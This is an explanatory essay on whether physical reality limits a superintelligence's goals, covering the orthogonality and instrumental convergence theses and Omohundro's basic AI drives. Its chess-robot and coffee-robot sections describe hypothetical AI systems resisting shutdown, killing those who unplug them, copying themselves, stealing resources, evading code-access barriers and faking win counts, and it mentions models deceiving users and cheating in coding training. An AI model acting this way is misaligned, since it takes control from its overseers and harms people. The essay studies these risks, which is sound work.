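# Does physical reality limit what a superintelligence can want?

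## Goals, optimisers and four ways physics might limit them

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often rely on a two-part argument about the goals of very capable machines. The first part, the orthogonality thesis, is that such a machine could have almost any ultimate aim, including aims that strike people as pointless. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many of the steps it would take toward its aim, such as gathering resources, are nonetheless predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both theses and gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

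The steps are predictable largely because nearly everything an agent might do takes matter, energy and time. Critics suggest that physical reality may also rule out or gradually erode some ultimate aims, or determine which objects can have aims at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, rejects the scenario of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

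### Goals and the systems that have them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. If someone saves money to spend time with her sister, the time together is her final goal and saving is an instrumental one. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom notes that most people seem to value their own survival for its own sake, but a machine might value survival only for the work it could do by surviving. Both would escape a fire, but the machine would no longer value its survival once the work was finished or a replacement could do it better.

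Under these definitions, a system needs very little to count as "wanting" something. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines goal-oriented behaviour only as continuing to change the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The system need not have human-like desires or feelings. Some critics think this is too little to count as having a goal, and their objection is part of the dispute about whether physics limits goals.

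An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score best by some standard. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses a stricter definition, in which the search must run inside the system and the system must explicitly represent the standard. The paper's example of something that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but compares no alternatives; its designer did that earlier. Human brains do qualify, and they show that an optimiser can apply a different standard from the one that shaped it. Natural selection produced them by favouring, roughly, whatever spread genes, but they now search for other things, and some people decide not to have children.

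*The ground of optimization* offers a rival definition that doesn't involve search. It defines an optimising system as any physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small range of end states, and continues to do so after a disturbance. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak example. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system a stronger example, because the robot can carry the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. A tiny change in the robot's memory would also be enough to redirect the ball, whereas no comparably tiny change would redirect a ball rolling on its own. *Defining optimization* accepts that balls in valleys count, but treats agents as the more interesting class. The argument about superintelligence needs the narrower sense because it concerns agents that compare plans. The broad sense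 matters when asking what kinds of object can have goals.

A superintelligence is a system far better than any human at achieving goals across nearly all domains. This excludes chess programs, which beat every human player but can do little else. "Intelligence" in this debate means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, because "intelligence" has too many connotations. The orthogonality thesis will seem strange to anyone who takes intelligence to include good judgement about what is worth doing. Bostrom does not need to deny that such judgement exists, because he uses "intelligence" only in the narrower sense.

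### Choosing between plans

Decision theorists describe a competent chooser by means of expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is a weighted average: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, then add up the results. In symbols, for an act A and its possible outcomes o,

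EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o).

An agent that follows the theory picks the act with the highest total.

A driver wants to reach Leeds by evening, but the tank is low. Arriving has a utility of 10 and failing to arrive has a utility of 0. Driving straight on gives a 60 per cent chance of arriving, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Stopping for fuel first raises the chance to 90 per cent and the expected utility to 9, so the driver should stop.

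A driver going to Hull with the same odds as the one going to Leeds would get the same values, 6 for driving on and 9 for stopping, and so would also stop for fuel. Fuel is an instrumental goal for both drivers, who want it only to reach their destinations. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses drivers and fuel to make this point about AI. But if the stop were unpleasant enough to lower the value of every outcome by 4 units, stopping would be worth only 5, and both drivers would do better to drive on.

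In the formula, the probabilities describe the world, or the agent's view of it, and the utilities describe what the agent wants. The theory leaves the utilities almost entirely open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Christian Tarsney writes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that expected utility maximisation is an assumption about how an agent chooses means, and is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The assumption is still an idealisation. Tarsney calls it substantive, and doubts the popular argument that enough optimisation would force any agent to satisfy it.

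### Two theses that do different work

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could combine with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the convergence thesis implies the other. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of mind and goal are possible, and Bostrom is explicit that a possible combination need not be easy to build. Convergence concerns what would be useful to agents, given their goals and their world. Suppose every goal were behind a locked door and each door needed a different key. Any mind could still have any goal, but agents would share almost no subgoals beyond staying alive to use their keys. Now suppose instead that every sufficiently intelligent mind became benevolent.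 Orthogonality would be false, but those minds would still want energy for things like running hospitals.

Together, the theses allow limited predictions. If orthogonality holds, nobody can infer an agent's final goal from its intelligence alone. Bostrom points out that an observer may instead know what the designers intended and trust their skill, or know that the agent is a copy of a human mind and may have inherited that person's motives. An observer with neither kind of knowledge can still use convergence to predict some of the agent's behaviour. Bostrom imagines one machine whose goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island and another whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. Someone who didn't know which had just been started could reasonably expect it to seek computing power and avoid destruction.

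That prediction covers general kinds of step but not the particular ones. A superintelligence might get its resources in ways no human would think of, and Bostrom adds that rivals with similar powers complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. Even the general prediction may not cover some choices. Most real options open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that an observer who knows nothing of an agent's final goals cannot always say which option gives it more power, meaning more ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. He thinks the prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reaches the more sceptical conclusion that the leading defences of the convergence thesis do not establish it in the strong form that warnings about power-seeking AI require.

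### Four questions about physics

The driver's sum helps sort out the dispute. Physics plainly affects its probabilities, but it is harder to tell whether physics also affects its utilities. People who say that physics constrains goals may have any of four questions in mind.

The question may be whether physics limits what a goal-seeker can achieve. It does, and almost nobody disputes this. Bostrom himself describes a superintelligence whose self-copying probes spread through space at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach. An agent that wanted more paperclips than the reachable matter allows would fail to get them, but that would not stop it from wanting them, just as many people have wanted a perpetual motion machine. The disagreement is about three further questions.

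An agent's goal may refer to something that doesn't exist. A farmer who wants above all to please the storm god can act on that goal while he believes in the god. If he learns meteorology and stops believing, it is unclear which weather, if any, counts as success. An agent's utilities attach to items in its ontology, which is its inventory of what exists. When the ontology changes, it may be unclear what the utilities should attach to. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goal to fit a new ontology.

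Whether a goal can survive learning and competition is a separate question from whether it refers to real things. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, but argues that, among agents that learn, alter themselves and compete, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open would tend to beat those with a narrow goal to protect. The mechanism is selection, in which variants that persist and copy themselves better become more common, whatever anyone intends. Physics matters here because these agents compete for the same matter and energy.

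The remaining dispute is whether having a goal requires a certain kind of physical system. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also from If Anyone Builds It, compares intelligence with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all are engines because of what they do. If goals are like that, silicon can support them as well as neurons can. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, the view that the same mental state or goal can exist in different kinds of physical system. Opponents hold that only some systems, such as living bodies that must keep themselves going, have purposes of their own, and that a machine carries out the purposes of its makers.

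These questions can have different answers, though they are easy to conflate. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, for example, touches all three in one sentence when it describes an advanced system's goal as "physically embedded in a learned ontology, a self-model, and a competitive environment". But an agent with no rivals would escape competition and still have a problem if it discovered that its goal refers to nothing. A machine might also hold one goal steady for a million years, and a sceptic could still consistently deny that it had ever had a goal.

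### The eight cases

Eight cases help to distinguish the questions. Half of them concern limits on achievement. Almost nobody disputes these limits, but they get this much space because they give rise to the shared subgoals, and a critic who thinks that physics also shapes final goals will naturally look to them for the source of that influence.

| Case | What it isolates | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
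| The paperclip maximiser | Whether great intelligence would dislodge a pointless goal | Can a goal survive learning? |
| The chess program | How one fixed aim gives rise to subgoals that other aims would share | How do limits on achievement shape subgoals? |
| The maze with an off switch | Whether most goals favour keeping options open, in a formal model | How do limits on achievement shape subgoals? |
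| The agent on an energy budget | Whether thermodynamics decides anything beyond the cost of acting | Do limits on achievement reach the final goal? |
| The diamond maximiser | What becomes of a goal when the agent's physics turns out to be wrong | Must a goal refer to what really exists? |
| The AI among competitors | Whether rivals with other goals would displace the original one | Can a goal survive competition? |
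| The torpedo and the bacterium | Whether a machine and a living cell that both steer have purposes in the same sense | Does having a goal require a certain kind of physical system? |
| Language-model agents | Whether working AI systems pursue the subgoals that the theory predicts | How do limits on achievement shape subgoals in practice? |

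## The paperclip maximiser and whether any goal fits any intelligence

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. It has nothing against people and may understand them very well. But human bodies contain matter that could become paperclips, and humans might try to stop it, so it kills them. It then turns the Earth and whatever else it can reach into paperclips. In Bostrom's version, it counts every paperclip in its future light cone, the region of space and time that its actions could affect, given that nothing travels faster than light.

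The goal is deliberately silly, because if the machine wanted knowledge or beauty, someone could say that its intelligence had led it there. If a superintelligence could want only paperclips, then intelligence doesn't guarantee sensible goals, let alone kind ones. Bostrom uses such examples to warn against projecting human motives onto other minds. He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky: old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would share a human's idea of who is attractive. Anyone who feels that a clever machine would get bored with paperclips may be making the same mistake. Even the alien would probably care about things like food and injury, because it evolved, but a machine need not.

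### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense of planning skill. In the expected utility formula, an agent uses that skill to estimate the probabilities and search through the possible acts, while its goal affects only the utilities. Someone could take the planner that was trying to reach Leeds and replace "arrives by evening" with "number of paperclips", and it would pursue the new goal with the same skill. Bostrom therefore pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where more or less every point stands for a possible agent.

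The words "more or less" are needed because there are some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal must also be connected to an agent's decisions to count as the agent's own, and that takes processing power. A mind that badly wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, won't stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't rule out the paperclip machine, because its goal is simple and has nothing to do with its own intelligence.

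A more serious worry is that intelligence brings knowledge, and some knowledge may motivate whoever has it. Perhaps nobody could fully understand suffering and remain indifferent to it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If he was right, the machine could learn everything about suffering and still want only paperclips. Hume's view supports Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs alone can motivate, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them. An agent might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or its workings might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although its makers could still direct it at any goal.

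Bostrom deals with reason in much the same way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be irrational in Parfit's sense and still be a superb planner. He likewise says that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine could plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

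The thesis is hard to refute largely because it defines intelligence so narrowly. But the definition can't settle whether a mind could become a superb planner in every domain while keeping any goal at all, because that depends on how minds work.

### What a denier would have to believe

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues for the orthogonality thesis by working out what someone who denied it would have to believe. He admits that the thesis is false if read literally, because an agent may want to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, and a goal may take five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

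Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Any measurable goal can supply the signal, so the thesis holds for AIXI. But no computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like agent, with its impossible resources, trying to design a realistic machine that shares its goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible, whether or not anyone ever builds it.

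Someone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goal G, even this designer would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal. They must also say that a human society would fail given a million years, vast resources and every incentive to succeed, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce such a machine. Because Armstrong counts an organised society as a kind of goal-seeking system, they must also say that a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G by its own efforts. Armstrong finds this last claim especially hard to believe, given what people will do when they have a strong enough reason.

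He also argues from Oracles, superintelligences that accurately answer questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to a machine with human-level ability and some goal G. The machine queries the Oracle about the results of each available action, then takes the action that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. So if no such agent can exist, nobody can build an Oracle. That would be odd, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

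Armstrong directs most of this argument at convergence, the idea that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. If that were true, designers who wanted some other goal would see the change coming, try everything to prevent it, and always fail. He grants that his argument is weaker against a milder view he calls incompleteness, that there are some large categories of goals no human-designed superintelligence could have.

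Even so, only an extreme critic, who says that G is impossible by any method, ever, is committed to all those failures. Few critics need to say that. One might think that a superintelligence with goal G could exist but that the methods people use would hardly ever produce it. Another might think that G is unstable, so that any small slip during learning would make the machine drift towards something else. Neither has to believe that the million-year project would fail. The argument from Oracles has a similar gap, because the first superintelligence might arrive by some route that restricts its goals, before anyone manages to build an Oracle.

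Armstrong concedes part of this. He says his arguments make the thesis likelier for the agents people could build but don't prove it. In a draft also titled *General purpose intelligence*, he aimed only to make people who assume that a clever AI would find the right morality offer positive arguments for that assumption. He did well by that standard, since later critics do offer arguments.

### The weak form and the strong form

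Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article by Yudkowsky and others, addresses how much harder it would be to build a mind with one goal than with another. In its thought experiment, aliens offer humans a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would also remember to eat, do useful research and plan ahead. According to the weak form of the thesis, since the problem is solvable, some possible agent would solve it because it wants paperclips.

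Strong orthogonality is the further claim that building such an agent adds no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve its goal. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But if a superintelligence could achieve a result when the aliens paid for it, Arbital holds that an agent that simply wanted the result could do at least as well, and that its mind need not be twisted or defective.

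Strong orthogonality could turn out to be false even if paperclip maximisers are possible. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only through a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. A superintelligence working for the aliens' money would need no blind spot and might be far more capable. Arbital says it would also count against the thesis if an agent had unusual trouble keeping a particular goal while rewriting itself. The article expects no such trouble, because Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, since he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them. A paperclip maximiser would similarly refuse to become benevolent, because a benevolent successor would make fewer paperclips.

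A sceptic might say that arguments like these prove too much. If the space of possible minds is large enough to include some that want only paperclips, it presumably also includes some that believe 2 + 2 = 5, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to believe that. According to Arbital, the number of possible minds does support only a very weak version of the thesis. The stronger reply is that a false belief about arithmetic would spoil the machine's plans, while an odd goal need not. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is a question of fact. A machine that asked only questions of this kind would never consider the value of human life, so it would never need to dispute it.

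The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, thought it expressed far too much confidence in the thesis. Yudkowsky had given the thesis a 99 per cent chance of being true, taking it to mean roughly that a paperclip maximiser could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99 per cent was too high even if the efficiency figure were only 50 per cent. If some goals turn out to be a handicap, he expected human values to be among them sooner than paperclips, which would be bad for humans. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, which holds that goals and beliefs can't be separated so cleanly, also challenges the strong form of the thesis, but neither challenge refutes the weak form.

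### One kind of intelligence or two

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for planning skill but deny that it supports the usual warning about AI. That warning combines the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. A machine that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. People can ask whether their goals are any good, so such a machine could too. They find orthogonality plausible only for "instrumental intelligence", which finds means to a given end and never examines the end.

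Suppose a greatly improved Go program works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. It is now reasoning about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop before reaching the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

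The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all of this is instrumental intelligence. The machine can think about its goal, but its only standard for judging whether ecosystem preservation would be a better one is paperclips, so it asks whether switching would lead to more of them. Usually it wouldn't, but it might if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the machine adopted the new goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine complied.

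The example of the general seems to support Häggström more than the philosophers who chose it. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so she is revising a subgoal to serve a goal she keeps. People do sometimes turn against their deepest aims, but they usually have other aims to judge them by, whereas the imagined machine has only one.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a pure, stable final goal, which is part of what the critics dispute.

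### Knowing what is right

The circle matters most if there are objective moral truths. Häggström argues that such truths would change the paperclip machine's goal only if they exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but can't rule it out, and accepts that it would defeat most of his case. Even then, humans might not survive, because the true morality might call for replacing them with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

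Moral realism and internalism both have substantial support among philosophers. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics. About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation, and 45 per cent rejected or leaned against it. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, which would mean that fewer specialists hold both views than these figures suggest.

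Dung argues that even realism and a strong internalism together wouldn't make a superintelligence good. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong, because a sincere judgement would move her. A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said.

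A realist could answer that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgement is missing some knowledge, and so isn't a superintelligence. Arbital's response is that if, without that knowledge, the machine can still predict everything humans will say about ethics and build structures around stars to capture their energy, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't change what it can do.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that insensitivity to morality might make a mind less intelligent. According to Dung, Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and proposes that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Dung replies that this would give a superintelligence moral understanding, whereas the thesis is about what it wants. Railton's evidence would damage the thesis only if it showed that not caring about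 morality, as opposed to not understanding it, makes a mind worse at solving problems.

People do change their final goals after reflection, though, so a defender of the thesis has to explain why a machine wouldn't. Dung suggests that the true final goals of humans may be drives like those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. This is hard to accept, because hunger strikers choose to refuse food. His other suggestion, that humans and machines are very different, is easier to defend, but it means that human experience can't settle whether a machine would change its goals.

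### Possible minds and likely ones

In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel allows that the orthogonality thesis may be true, but asks, "Who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" His Interdependency Thesis is that, in the actual world, intelligence and final goals depend closely on each other, so some goals are much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence. He accuses Bostrom of treating intelligence as if it existed in a mathematical vacuum. He thinks a superintelligence built to calculate digits of pi would very likely end up with some less idiotic goal if it were connected to the real world.

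Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI, couldn't see why the machine would come to see its goal as stupid, or why it would act on that opinion when changing the goal would mean calculating fewer digits of pi. Goertzel doesn't explain how this would happen. But he has a point about Bostrom's remark that a pi calculator would probably be easier to build than a machine with humane values. The remark is about likelihood, so the orthogonality thesis can't support it. The exchange settled little, and Goertzel said that intuition was far stronger than reason on both sides.

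A more recent version of the claim does include a mechanism. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, describes it in a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, *Dialogue: is there a natural abstraction of good*. He accepts that a system could have great strategic ability and no morality. But he thinks that, in practice, the most efficient way to gain strategic ability is to learn nearly all human concepts, including the concept of the good, and make them more coherent. In his view, language models reached this point between the ability levels of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and making AI systems behave well is now much easier than he once thought.

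His evidence is mostly his own long experience of talking to the models, and he says existing benchmarks measure the change poorly. He also concedes that, as of 2026, models often try to deceive their users, and he compares them to a student who has understood calculus but still makes mistakes in the exam. Alfour objects that nobody has yet found a single natural concept of the good, and that a model can more easily learn what people believe about goodness than what goodness is. Dung's distinction also applies here, because a model could learn the concept perfectly and use it only to predict what will please people. Deception is what one would expect if this were happening, though it doesn't prove that it is.

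Some evidence from training points the other way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a score that its trainers define, and Dung notes that they can use almost any score, including a pointless one. Game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because circling earned points. But a trained system doesn't always end up wanting the score, just as people don't want what natural selection favoured. Dung also leaves open whether training on an arbitrary score could produce the whole range of a superintelligence's abilities, and Davidad's account gives one reason to doubt that it could. Yet Davidad also criticises reinforcement learning on coding tasks for rewarding models that cheat, so on his account a model's behaviour still depends a good deal on how people train it.

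Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures the remaining dispute by treating a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals and asking where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if orthogonality holds in this sense, and they all end at the true morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. They could also all end at a single goal that isn't moral. The philosopher Nick Land, who rejects orthogonality, expects intelligence to end up pursuing more intelligence. If there are instead a moderate number of endpoints, designers would need to start a machine close enough to a good one.

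The arguments for the weak form don't establish how many endpoints there are. They make it very plausible that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, but they don't show how likely it is that anyone will build one, or that its goal would last if someone did. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from a particular team with particular methods, probably aimed at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to that team mainly as a warning that making the machine intelligent won't make its goals good.

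## The chess program and the subgoals most goals share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that a team that heeded this warning and chose a goal that looks harmless, such as winning at chess, could still build a dangerous machine. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he said that unless its makers took great care, a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources.

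The robot wouldn't want any of these things for their own sake. Omohundro derives them from the goal of winning games and the robot's ability to foresee the effects of its actions. In the paper behind the lecture, *The Basic AI Drives*, he called them "drives", meaning tendencies a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

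### From winning games to robbing banks

A robot that finds a faster way to search through moves will play better in every later game, so it has reason to improve itself early. But a careless change to its own code could also alter its goal, which would lead to a worse future by the standard of its current goal. So it would first study its own workings and clarify what its goal is. Its makers might try to prevent this by denying it access to its code, or by giving it a kind of revulsion to changing itself. Omohundro expects a powerful system to look for ways around either barrier. It could, for instance, build a second machine to do the forbidden computing.

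Some of the robot's improvements would be to its preferences. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles, using up energy it could have spent on chess, and a rival could charge it a fare for each trip. According to a standard theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in such ways acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor already exploits, but a machine that can inspect itself could look for all of them in advance. Omohundro concludes that such a machine would come close to the perfectly rational agent of decision theory and would write out its utility function, the rule that assigns a utility to each outcome. Bostrom expects less coherence, because an agent that never meets a cunning bookmaker loses little by having some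 incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

The utility function would then be the most valuable thing the robot had. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines someone trying to make the robot play draughts as well. Like the paperclip maximiser, the robot would resist, because the change would make it play less chess. But a system might accept some changes to its utility function. If it were short of memory, it might delete parts that it never expects to use. If it had enemies, it might add a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm its other goals, and let them see this desire to deter them. If it were very poor, it might accept money to start promoting a marketer's products. In all these cases, the system judges the change by the goal it already has.

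What the robot protects depends on how its makers wrote its goal. The robot keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can increase the number directly and never play again. Falsifying the count would not help if the goal is to win actual games.

A robot that wants to win chess games has reason to stay plugged in, because it can't win any without power. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, though adults in his audiences have objected angrily. If a roboticist kept trying to unplug the robot, it would have reason to stop him permanently, since a utility function that counts only chess games gives no negative weight to murder. The robot could also keep copies of itself in many places, so that losing one would matter less.

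The robot could play better chess with more processors for its search and more money for chess books and tutors, and its goal doesn't rule out robbing banks to get that money. It would also allocate its resources carefully. If an extra hour of computing adds more wins when spent on openings than on endgames, the robot will shift time to openings until the difference disappears. Omohundro expects it to allocate every joule of energy and every atom the same way.

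Real chess programs do none of this. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that they never could, because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of positions and moves that its makers defined. More computing power lets the program search that set more deeply, but no position in it represents the machine's plug. This seems right about ordinary chess engines. Omohundro's robot differs because its goal refers to games won in the world and it knows enough to predict what the roboticist will do next. Its drives depend on that knowledge as much as on its goal.

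### Bostrom's list

Bostrom's 2012 list has five subgoals: self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. It overlaps heavily with Omohundro's list, but it has no separate entry for consistency and treats efficiency as part of technology, which for a superintelligence would include self-copying spacecraft. Bostrom also says more than Omohundro about when each subgoal is worth having.

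Survival, for example, matters less to a program that can copy itself to another computer, since the other copy will keep pursuing the same goal if one stops. Bostrom therefore considers keeping the goal more fundamental than keeping the body. More intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers might likewise need less knowledge of its own. New technology can also leave an agent worse off. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have correctly understood that the looms would harm them.

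He is least cautious about resources. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could still use more resources after making them, because it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It could check, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do and can use the resources without giving up anything it values. The argument weakens when it would have to give something up, or when rivals have already taken everything within reach.

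### Two machines and a power cut

Imagine a computer on the ground floor of an office that plays chess online and wins 50 games a day. Another computer beside it calculates a billion digits of pi a day. It is the start of a 30-day month, and in three days an electrician will cut off the ground floor's power until the month ends. Either program could move to a computer upstairs, but it would lose a day's work. The chess program will win 150 games that month if it stays and 1,450 if it moves. The other program will calculate 3 billion digits if it stays and 29 billion if it moves. The two programs have unrelated goals, but each should move to achieve more of its own.

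Now suppose the electrician is going to rewire the upper floor instead. Both programs should stay where they are. Their goals haven't changed, but the best first step has reversed because a plan has to fit the actual wiring. Someone who knew about the wiring could predict what both programs would do without knowing anything about chess or pi, but someone who knew both goals and had the wrong floor would get both predictions wrong.

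Adapting to the environment is also a subgoal that most goals share, although neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists it separately. An agent that ignored its surroundings would fail at almost anything it tried. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, which changes its plans as soon as an opponent obstructs them but never decides to go easy on the opponent. Arbital adds that two strong engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a chess problem in the same way. Greater skill brings an agent's behaviour closer to what works best in its situation. Someone who watched a machine change its methods whenever the world changed might conclude that the world was changing its final goal, when only its subgoals had changed.

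Unlike the other two, a third program whose goal is to use as little electricity as possible would stay on the ground floor and accept the power cut, or switch itself off at once. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, from a forum where many AI safety researchers post, mentions this kind of goal and the goal of being as unintelligent as possible. It also describes a weak AI that destroys itself so that a stronger AI with the same goal can have everything.

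A brief task might also give an agent little reason to protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot sent to fetch a cup of coffee. In the version given in the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI*, the robot disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that anybody will press the switch during the errand, and a one in a hundred chance that disabling it will break the robot, the robot is more likely to deliver the coffee if it leaves the switch alone.

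Each program in the office has only one goal, which makes it easy to predict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals, and that survival may serve one of them without serving the whole set. If the chess program cared more about cooperating with the electrician than about chess, it might let him shut it down. Sharadin raises a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The convergence argument needs an account of what it is for a step to "promote" a goal, and he argues that the available accounts undermine Bostrom's version of the argument. Neither criticism affects the power cut, because being shut down would leave the programs with fewer wins and digits. But both make it harder to generalize from such cases to other agents, and mathematicians have since tried to prove for which goals and environments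 the pattern holds.

### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Of these subgoals, protecting the final goal matters most to whether a goal can last. Almost nobody denies that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep it. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to whatever ends one has, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of the convergence thesis can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want the thesis to apply to agents that have no good reasons for their ends.

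In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day without pressing it and wakes up the next morning with no interest in the wall. She worked towards the goal on the first day, and by the time she stopped, it was no longer her goal. So there seems to be no time at which she failed to take the means to a goal she had.

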